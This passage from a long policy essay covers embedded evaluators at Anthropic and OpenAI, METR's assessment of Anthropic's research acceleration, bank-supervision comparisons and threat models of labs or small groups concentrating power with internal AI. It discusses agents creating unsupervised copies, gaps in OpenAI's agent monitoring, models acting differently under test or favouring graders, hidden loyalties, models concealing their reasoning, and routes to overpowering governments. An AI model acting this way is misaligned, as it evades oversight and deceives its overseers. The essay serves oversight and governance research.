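Some harm can happen during internal deployment, before the finished model is tested. An AI agent might, for example, set up unsupervised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development.

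Other risks depend on how the company runs the model, including whether its monitoring covers every agent and what staff do after an alert. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, they found vulnerabilities in the version OpenAI used up to July 21. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. The vulnerabilities were in the monitoring system, so someone with only a copy of the model could not have found them.

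Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and UK AISI could not rule this out in its replays. An evaluator inside the lab can read records of a model's ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test, and can examine earlier snapshots of the model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint research with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour what their graders preferred over what users asked for as reinforcement learning continued. Testing the final snapshot might reveal that tendency, but not when it began or which part of the training produced it.

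Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its argument establishes that evaluators need more access, but not that they would use it well. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Tests are difficult to repeat inside a lab, where staff may retrain the model between attempts.

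### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six people from METR had started working inside the company. Its aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a lab's systems and what the lab itself understands (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). The METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report (*Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood*, Sizov, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues, which could help the evaluators pick up some of the staff's tacit knowledge. Anthropic's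 other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score through an unintended shortcut.

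| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, ongoing | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to an agreed scope, on site |
| Payment | METR takes no money but gets free use of models | METR follows the same policy |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |
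| Power over publication | No veto | Can request a delay |
| Freedom to discuss limits | METR can say whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot fell short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman pledged.

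A fixed scope restricts evaluators most when they find something they were not looking for. Suppose Transluce's staff are reviewing tests for deception and notice that some agents run without monitoring. With employee-like access, they could look into it that afternoon, but under a fixed scope they might first have to ask OpenAI to extend the project.

Labs also have a legitimate reason to limit evaluators' access, because an evaluator that knows the secrets of several labs is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it now holds much more valuable information.

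Anthropic can redact certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. This right is narrower than OpenAI's, though much depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the last category. OpenAI can also ask for delays. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by almost half during a two-month delay, so the findings may describe models that the lab has already replaced.

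### METR's investigation of research speed at Anthropic

METR had been checking Anthropic's claims about AI research acceleration for months before its staff started working inside the company. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the response options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

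A larger gap in the argument was that Anthropic had considered the danger of AI automating research completely, but not that AI could greatly speed up research before then. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6.

METR then set out to measure the acceleration directly. It had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on the question from August 12 to October 29, or about half a year's work for one person. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. The company also provided training metrics, computing budgets, staffing data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

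METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. One of the most useful facts it received was when each model became available to most employees, which outsiders would need to know to measure the release lag. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

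In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

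METR offered two possible explanations for why the estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without the added help from AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It was less sure about other explanations, and thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said AI let people try experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two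 to set up.

In an informal Slack poll, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra shows how it could be compatible with overall progress only doubling in speed. She divides progress into growth in training compute and improvements in algorithms. Suppose each had contributed one unit a year. If compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to contribute three units a year, triple their earlier contribution, to double the total from two units to four.

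Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments are equally important, and the number of experiments stays the same, the rate of progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Cotra uses a range of two to three times faster progress, which implies four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find.

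The close match with the staff poll may be a coincidence, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour accounted for 70% of progress on algorithms instead of half, tripling that progress would need about five times as much labour. The calculation still shows that personal productivity can rise a lot while the pace of AI progress rises much less.

METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can grade, so it may exaggerate progress on less tidy work. Anthropic's models already get most of the answers right on many benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure. METR reported that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that this might change. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over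 the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Outsiders could have learned some of this without METR. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, and that another of its system cards gave about 1.7. But METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, so its access probably changed the minds of people who already followed the subject closely. The access also gave the public an estimate from outside the company.

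### What reached the public

Information went from Anthropic to METR and then from METR to everyone else, and much more of it was lost at the second stage. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than the one it announced on October 15, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material, which METR could describe only in general terms, included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

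Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how one lab doubled its pace would help its competitors do the same. It also suits Anthropic commercially, and nobody outside the company can check whether each redaction was necessary.

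METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers can examine the benchmark analysis to some extent but can't check the reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. Even Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, did not see the unredacted report.

The subject of the investigation probably made a difference. METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI examined the danger of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. The companies' redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. A lab can often discuss its safeguards without helping a rival train a better model, but evidence about research speed is useful to rivals for the same reason it is useful to regulators.

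METR's access still revealed that Anthropic privately thought AI might have doubled the company's research speed, though the company said publicly in August that it had not yet done so. Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was a speedup of just under 2x, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x.

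The public statement was compatible with all of this, so a law against false statements might not have applied. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which mattered because Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is a doubling of the pace. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR, 2026, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

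METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low in its August report. In a review of that section published on October 20, METR agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

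METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples the company had withheld from the public. Readers who couldn't see those examples had reason to lower their opinion of the monitoring but couldn't tell by how much.

One remedy would be to give the full evidence to officials who must keep it secret. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the complete METR report and whatever else the company knows. This would protect the material from competitors, but Congress would need people who could interpret it.

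### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company, too small and too weak to restrain it.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. It refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme supported by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

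METR responds to the first complaint mostly by disclosing conflicts of interest. During the acceleration assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR told readers this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR is also funded by donations, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it reviews. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026.

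METR's record is also some evidence of its independence. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and October, and in November it told investors and the public that the company had understated its acceleration. METR was clearly willing to embarrass Anthropic, though nobody can know whether evaluators without friends there would have been harsher.

Gyges's point about size is harder to answer. METR had about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people could analyse one question for eleven weeks, especially when the company had already collected the data. But Amodei's pledge seems to require evaluators to watch every training run, follow every incident and verify that managers keep their promises, which is too much for a team that size. More money would help, but METR would have to compete with the labs for the few people who can do this work.

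Gyges is largely right about authority. Anthropic gave up the power to veto METR's publications, but METR has no legal right to be in the building. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including METR's technical contact, which shows that an evaluator can lose its most helpful source inside a lab without losing any formal right of access.

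Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company remains responsible for the safety of its models and that evaluators help make its accountability easier to verify. This role is more modest than restraining the company, and METR can fill it without legal powers. Problems arise when people treat the presence of an evaluator as a substitute for a regulator.

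### Internal auditors and large firms

A lab could also rely on internal auditors, employees who check other departments and normally report to a committee of the board. They can stay for years, learn the company's systems and read everything without raising fears of a leak. This could make it easier for them than for a visiting team to follow a model that changes every week.

But internal auditors work for the company they check, and the public rarely sees what they find. They are most useful when the board wants to know about a problem that managers would prefer to hide. If the directors also want to hide a risk, an internal auditor can report it elsewhere only by becoming a whistleblower.

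Large audit and consulting firms have more people, and they have established methods for sampling records, documenting evidence and reviewing one another's work. These firms suit the compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028. An accountant can check whether a lab ran every test its framework prescribed and obtained the right approvals. Deciding whether those tests would detect a deceptive model takes different expertise, which few of these firms have.

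Anthropic is trying to build outside evaluation capacity with Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That is many times what METR has recently raised, so Accenture could reach the necessary size much sooner than METR.

Accenture's independence is open to question, however. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. Accounting firms have faced a similar conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. Congress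 then barred auditors of listed companies from selling those companies many other services, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Anthropic acknowledges that embedded AI evaluation still has no standards for access or reporting, and no settled system of funding.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the use of resident examiners, government officials who work full-time inside the largest banks. Both METR and the examiners read internal records, talk to staff throughout the year and examine companies whose failure could hurt many outsiders. But the history of bank supervision suggests that putting capable people inside a company isn't enough.

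After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) found that they had been too deferential to the banks. Supervisors depended on banks for information and wanted to keep relations friendly, so they looked for problems and followed them up less forcefully. Staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One person told Beim's team that regulatory capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job.

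These supervisors had legal powers and public salaries, so deference can arise even without METR's dependence on goodwill. That dependence does make the problem worse, because a lab may be within its rights to become less helpful, whereas a bank that stops cooperating is breaking the law.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows two other ways supervision can go wrong. The bank's assets had roughly tripled, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to more than $211 billion two years later. The Federal Reserve concluded in its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew.

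Supervisors had, however, seen many of the bank's problems. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors also planned to lower its rating for managing the risk of rising interest rates, but the bank collapsed before they finished. The review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly, and attributed this partly to a policy change that had encouraged less assertive supervision.

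An embedded evaluator could miss a danger because a small team sees only part of a fast-changing company. More staff would help with this. The evaluator could also notice a danger but soften its description to preserve its access, and independent funding and a legal right of access would help with that. Finally, it could describe the danger plainly and the company could carry on anyway, a problem that only someone with authority over the company can solve.

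American bank supervisors have that authority. The examiner collects the evidence, and the agency behind the examiner can use powers that METR and its counterparts lack:

- It can examine all of a bank's affairs, including legally privileged documents, which the bank can hand over without losing the privilege against anyone else.
- It can issue subpoenas and question people under oath.
- It can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, and remove or ban its executives.
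- It can restrict a bank's growth, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo from 2018 to 2025.
- The authority that chartered a bank can close it, after which a receiver takes over.

Obstructing a bank examination is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. That threat gives bank staff a strong reason to answer honestly, though Gyges exaggerates slightly in writing that bank regulators send people to prison, since prosecutors and courts do that. A lab employee who misleads METR would ordinarily face whatever discipline the lab chose.

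The law also protects bank supervision from some conflicts of interest. A senior examiner who was recently responsible for a bank has to wait a year before working for it. OpenAI's protocol for its assessors includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, but these are contractual terms that a company and its assessors can change.

Embedded evaluators have more freedom to publish than bank examiners, who must keep almost everything they find confidential. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did not know about the 31 warnings until after it failed. METR published its conclusion about Anthropic in the same month the company planned to offer shares to the public. Investors could read it before deciding whether to buy, though they could not see most of the evidence behind it.

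## Whether a wider gap concentrates power

Most of the failures described so far involve AI systems doing something their makers did not want. A lab's leaders could also gain power over rivals or governments by using systems that work exactly as intended. Testing the systems for faults would not prevent this.

Power concentrates when a few people or organisations gain control over decisions that affect many others. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (control over knowledge), narrative (influence over what people hear and believe), authoritative (legal or official authority) and physical (force and control of infrastructure). Labs today have a lot of money and knowledge, while governments have legal authority and force. The worry is that a lab could turn its knowledge into authority or force before anyone could prevent it.

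According to *PowerBench* (2026), which tests whether language models help users who want to shift power, Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration as acquisition (a group gains power), disempowerment (other people lose it) and entrenchment (the change becomes hard to reverse). A wider gap between insiders and outsiders could contribute to such concentration in three relationships.

| Who gains power over whom | Acquisition | Disempowerment | Entrenchment |
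|---|---|---|---|
| A lab over its rivals | Much faster research | Rivals lose customers and staff | Profits pay for the chips that the next models need |
| A lab or small group over a government | Hacking or military abilities that the state lacks | Officials cannot refuse its demands | The state cannot function without its systems |
| A government over citizens or other states | Cheap surveillance, or models nobody else has | Voters, courts or allies cannot resist | Officials decide who gets the next models |

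A lead in technology does not necessarily concentrate power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone arguing that concentrated power leads to catastrophe has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

### The argument

Stix and colleagues try to give such an explanation in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, drawing partly on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Their argument concerns future systems that are better than the best human experts at political persuasion, military command and hacking. It has four premises:

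1. Internal AI systems give a lab large advantages over everyone else.
2. Only a few people control those systems.
3. Outsiders cannot detect how those people use them in time.
4. Anyone who does notice cannot stop them.

A lab needs only a large and lasting advantage to dominate its industry. A group trying to take power from a government would also need secrecy, unless it were strong enough to succeed openly.

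### How large a lead could grow

Once software can do an AI researcher's job, a lab can run as many copies as its computers allow, day and night. Stix and colleagues imagine a lab going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They think such a lab could enter almost any industry and outcompete firms that rely on human workers.

How far ahead this puts a lab depends on how soon its rivals can do the same. Stix and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so developers can get the same performance with a third of the training computation. Suppose internal AI raises one lab's yearly gain from three times to nine times. The lab then makes a normal year's progress in six months. If a rival that started level gets equally capable internal AI *D* years later, the leader's algorithms end up 9^*D* / 3^*D*, or 3^*D*, times as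 efficient as the rival's. That is 1.3 times if the rival takes three months and 3 times if it takes a year. After that, the lead stays constant unless each generation of AI speeds up research more than the last.

The leading labs have been close enough that the wait for another lab to catch up is likely to be short. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. Their unreleased systems seem close too, since OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 and separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption.

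Cotra doubts that labs would stay this close if AI greatly accelerated research, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger gap in capability. A lab three months ahead is 1.8 times as capable as its rival when capability doubles every 3.6 months, but would be 8 times as capable if it doubled every month. Governments could try to keep several labs at a similar level, but Cotra notes that companies in a tight race have less time to make their models safe.

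Competition among the leading companies also does little to help newcomers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which computing power produces better models, the models attract customers, and the revenue buys more computing power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of business use of language models through APIs, according to 2025 figures cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). A financial crash could reduce the number of competitors further. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler warns that dominant firms could then absorb weaker rivals, as happened with railways, unless regulators act first.

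A lab could also extend its lead by withholding models for safety reasons. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Customers would then get products built with the models but not the models themselves. This might protect the public from misuse, though Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". It would also give the labs sole use of the most powerful systems.

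VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. These requests for outside limits are some evidence that the labs are not planning to escape control. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Dario Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture". Rules can protect the companies that can best afford to follow them.

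### How few people it would take

People seizing power illegally have usually needed soldiers, police, clerks and engineers to cooperate. Any of them could refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist. The central idea of *AI-Enabled Coups* is that AI could do these people's jobs, so a leader would no longer need their cooperation. The AI might obey one person openly, or someone might have trained a hidden loyalty into it that testers failed to find.

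Secrecy would become easier too. Suppose a plan needs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plan has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and only 10 people need to know, the chance rises to about 90%. The 1% is a made-up figure, and real conspirators would choose people they trusted, but it is easier to find 10 such people than 200.

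Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the next model. The group might intend from the start to use it for themselves, or begin with harmless projects and gradually go further. Restricting access can be a sensible precaution, as it was during the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. But it also leaves fewer colleagues who could object, especially if they have signed strict confidentiality agreements.

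Even a very small group would depend on people outside the lab. Models run on chips in data centres that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and customers and investors pay for all of it. As AI does more of the research, a lab needs fewer staff but more computing power. Chipmakers and electricity companies could therefore keep their influence over a lab after its employees lose theirs.

Customers might also lose influence over labs. Stix and colleagues think that selling access to models could eventually earn a lab much less than using the models itself. Before then, a lab could sell older models to fund its secret ones. Its customers could still leave, but they couldn't object to the secret models without knowing about them.

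### Whether outsiders would notice

Outsiders can follow some of the labs' progress by watching them buy chips and build data centres. Stix and colleagues warn that a rapid improvement in software might need little new hardware, so this method could miss it.

Outsiders can also get evidence from public products. In 2025, users found that Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had standing instructions to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer appeared to confirm this, according to Stix and colleagues. Only the lab's own staff could find a similar instruction in an internal system.

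Those staff may well tell someone. So many people spoke to Mills that a project that alarmed many researchers would be unlikely to stay secret for long. But the sources mainly described how powerful the models were and how hard they were to control. A government would also need to know what a lab was using them for. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made other employees more cautious about discussing how the models are used.

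Leaks will probably also become less informative as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people will have seen that work themselves. Some of Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models could hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. If so, employees might read an agent's transcripts and still not learn what it was doing.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Governments have courts, police and armies, and in June 2026 the American government restrained a lab within days. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline soon after launching them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, officials lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

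This is strong evidence that the US government could still overrule a lab in 2026. It is weaker evidence that the government could do the same with internal models, because the directive concerned products that Anthropic had announced. Officials could not have acted so quickly against a model they had never heard of.

Stix and colleagues suggest several ways a group with much better AI could overcome a government's physical advantage. It could hack into automated military systems, exploit military AI that follows illegal orders, develop weapons in secret, or act before opponents had time to organise. All of these depend on abilities well beyond what anyone has shown publicly. Hacking automated weapons would also achieve much more against an army that relied on them heavily.

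A government that comes to depend on a lab could lose its advantage without a coup. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* describes a report warning that Western governments increasingly rely on private AI firms for strategic and security capabilities. In Cotra's extreme case, a country needs Claude to protect it from Claude because no other system is good enough. Officials could still order the company to stop, but that would disable their own defences.

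If AI replaces the people who might have refused an unlawful order, it matters whether the AI would refuse. *PowerBench* notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit using its models to help concentrate power illegitimately. But a helpful-only version would comply, and a lab's leaders can change its policies. Cotra would require labs to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. She adds that a third party would have to verify compliance.

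### When the government has the privileged access

Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the labs. The executive branch could then decide which values to train into the models and when to release them. Linch thought this would create its own problems of safety and concentrated power.

American policy moved somewhat in this direction in the summer of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen who got early access to their strongest models, through Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. In June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

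The following month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest frontier models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Outsiders could not easily check either account, and the government kept its framework for testing models confidential.

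Early access gives security firms time to repair flaws before attackers get similar models. AI Frontiers calls the time between internal use and public release an "adaptation buffer". Someone has to choose which firms get access, and a government may know better than a lab which systems are most critical. But a bank that gets a model two months before its competitors can also learn to use it two months earlier. An official who approves customers one by one could reward supporters or punish critics, and this would be hard to prove if the criteria were unpublished.

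Improving a government's absorptive capacity carries a similar risk, because the staff who can recognise a dangerous capability can often use it. The National Security Agency, for example, both protects American government networks and breaks other people's codes. It could use early knowledge of the encryption weaknesses to help people replace vulnerable systems, or to read the messages of those who had not yet replaced them.

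The argument about replacing staff applies to governments too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that voters normally keep a government's goals in line with their own by voting it out, but a government can also restrict what its citizens may do. AI could shift this balance if it let a leader run surveillance or policing without thousands of officials who might object. It is therefore safer if courts, legislators and independent testing bodies have some expertise as well as the executive, so they can check what the executive tells them.

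### Countries without a frontier lab

Even a close ally can lose access. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated reason was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. UK AISI's money and experience would be of little use in testing a model it could not obtain.

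Most countries have neither that skill nor that kind of relationship with the labs. Britain learned of the secret encryption weaknesses through classified channels. Countries outside such arrangements had to rely on public statements, though their banks and ministries may use the same algorithms. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes governments of the Global South as bystanders while the White House and the labs agreed on the September accord. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, feared that countries with the best AI would make decisions and respond to events much faster than those without it.

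Many governments respond by paying for their own data centres and models. Tran reviewed 72 works on AI sovereignty and related subjects and concluded that such assets provide only part of a country's practical independence. A model that runs inside a country may still need foreign chips, software and updates. Tran instead asks whether a country's institutions can:

- recognise and keep useful knowledge;
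- pass it from one institution to another;
- protect people who raise serious objections;
- authorise someone to correct a mistake;
- keep a workable alternative available.

Tran calls the last of these "retained option value". A ministry that wants to leave a cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets, rebuild its customised models and retrain its staff. If it can't do this without interrupting a public service, it has little bargaining power over the provider, whatever the law allows. A health service built around one lab's agents would be in the same position.

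Tran compares the United States, China and France, using published indicators and the literature. The indicators show each country's resources but mostly don't measure whether its institutions correct mistakes or could change supplier. English-language evidence on China is also uneven. The review therefore can't rank the three countries on the abilities Tran considers most important.

A country without a lab could still keep some independence fairly cheaply by writing contracts that let it move its data, keeping an open-weight model ready for essential services, and practising switching to it. The model would be some months behind the frontier, but a foreign company or government could not simply turn it off. However, national ownership would not guarantee that citizens benefit. Tran cites research finding that European debates about AI sovereignty have given more weight to competitiveness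 and independence from other jurisdictions than to citizens' own control.

### Telling a harmless lead from a dangerous one

To judge whether a lab's lead is dangerous, investigators would need to know not only its size but also what the lab does with it, who can direct the systems, and whether anyone could intervene.

| What to observe | Suggests a harmless lead | Suggests a dangerous lead |
|---|---|---|
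| Time rivals take to match the best internal model | A few months, and not rising | Longer with each generation |
| Use of the lab's computing power | Matches what the lab reports to overseers | Large unexplained projects, especially in hacking, persuasion or weapons |
| Control over instructions and logs | Several people must approve changes, and an outsider holds copies of the logs | One executive or small team can change or delete them |
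| Internal models' response to unlawful orders | They refuse in surprise tests, whoever gives the order | They comply, or make exceptions for particular people |
| The state's dependence on the lab | Essential services keep running in an exercise without its models | Defence or policing stops working |
| A government's choice of early users | Published criteria and decisions that courts can review | Secret criteria and case-by-case approval |

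By December 2026 there was reasonable public evidence on two points. The leading labs were still close to one another, which is reassuring, but the American government had approved early users case by case under rules it had not published. Most of the other evidence is inside the labs. An embedded evaluator could inspect access controls and compare computing records with what a lab had reported. A government could test its dependence on a lab by running essential services for a week without that lab's models.

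These signs matter most together. A lab that is a year ahead, but whose logs are held by outsiders and whose models refuse unlawful orders, might be less dangerous than one that is three months ahead and lets its chief executive secretly direct a helpful-only model.

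## Faster learning outside or slower development inside

Whether outsiders can keep up with a lab depends on how fast they learn about its systems and how fast those systems change. Governments could try to speed up the learning, slow the change, or both.

Suppose an assessment takes three months and a lab produces a materially stronger model every two months. Evaluators who start the day Model A appears will finish a month after the lab has moved on to Model B. If one team assesses the models in order, it falls another month behind with each one.

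| Model | Month it appears | Month one team reports | Month two teams report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 9 |

A second team stops the backlog from growing, but each report still comes out a month after the next model. Reports would describe the current model only if evaluators finished in under two months or the lab waited more than three months between models.

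METR has run into this problem when reviewing Anthropic. On May 8, when METR (2026) published its review of the February risk report, Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos Preview, a stronger model than the review covered, for 73 days. On November 5, METR gave its verdict on the models Anthropic had on July 15. Time horizons can double in the 113 days between those dates.

Late reports still have some value. Evaluators who understood July's models should find the next ones easier to assess, and a lab may change its security and monitoring less often than its models. But a regulator can't use a late report to decide whether a lab should start using a model.

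### Hiring and borrowing experts

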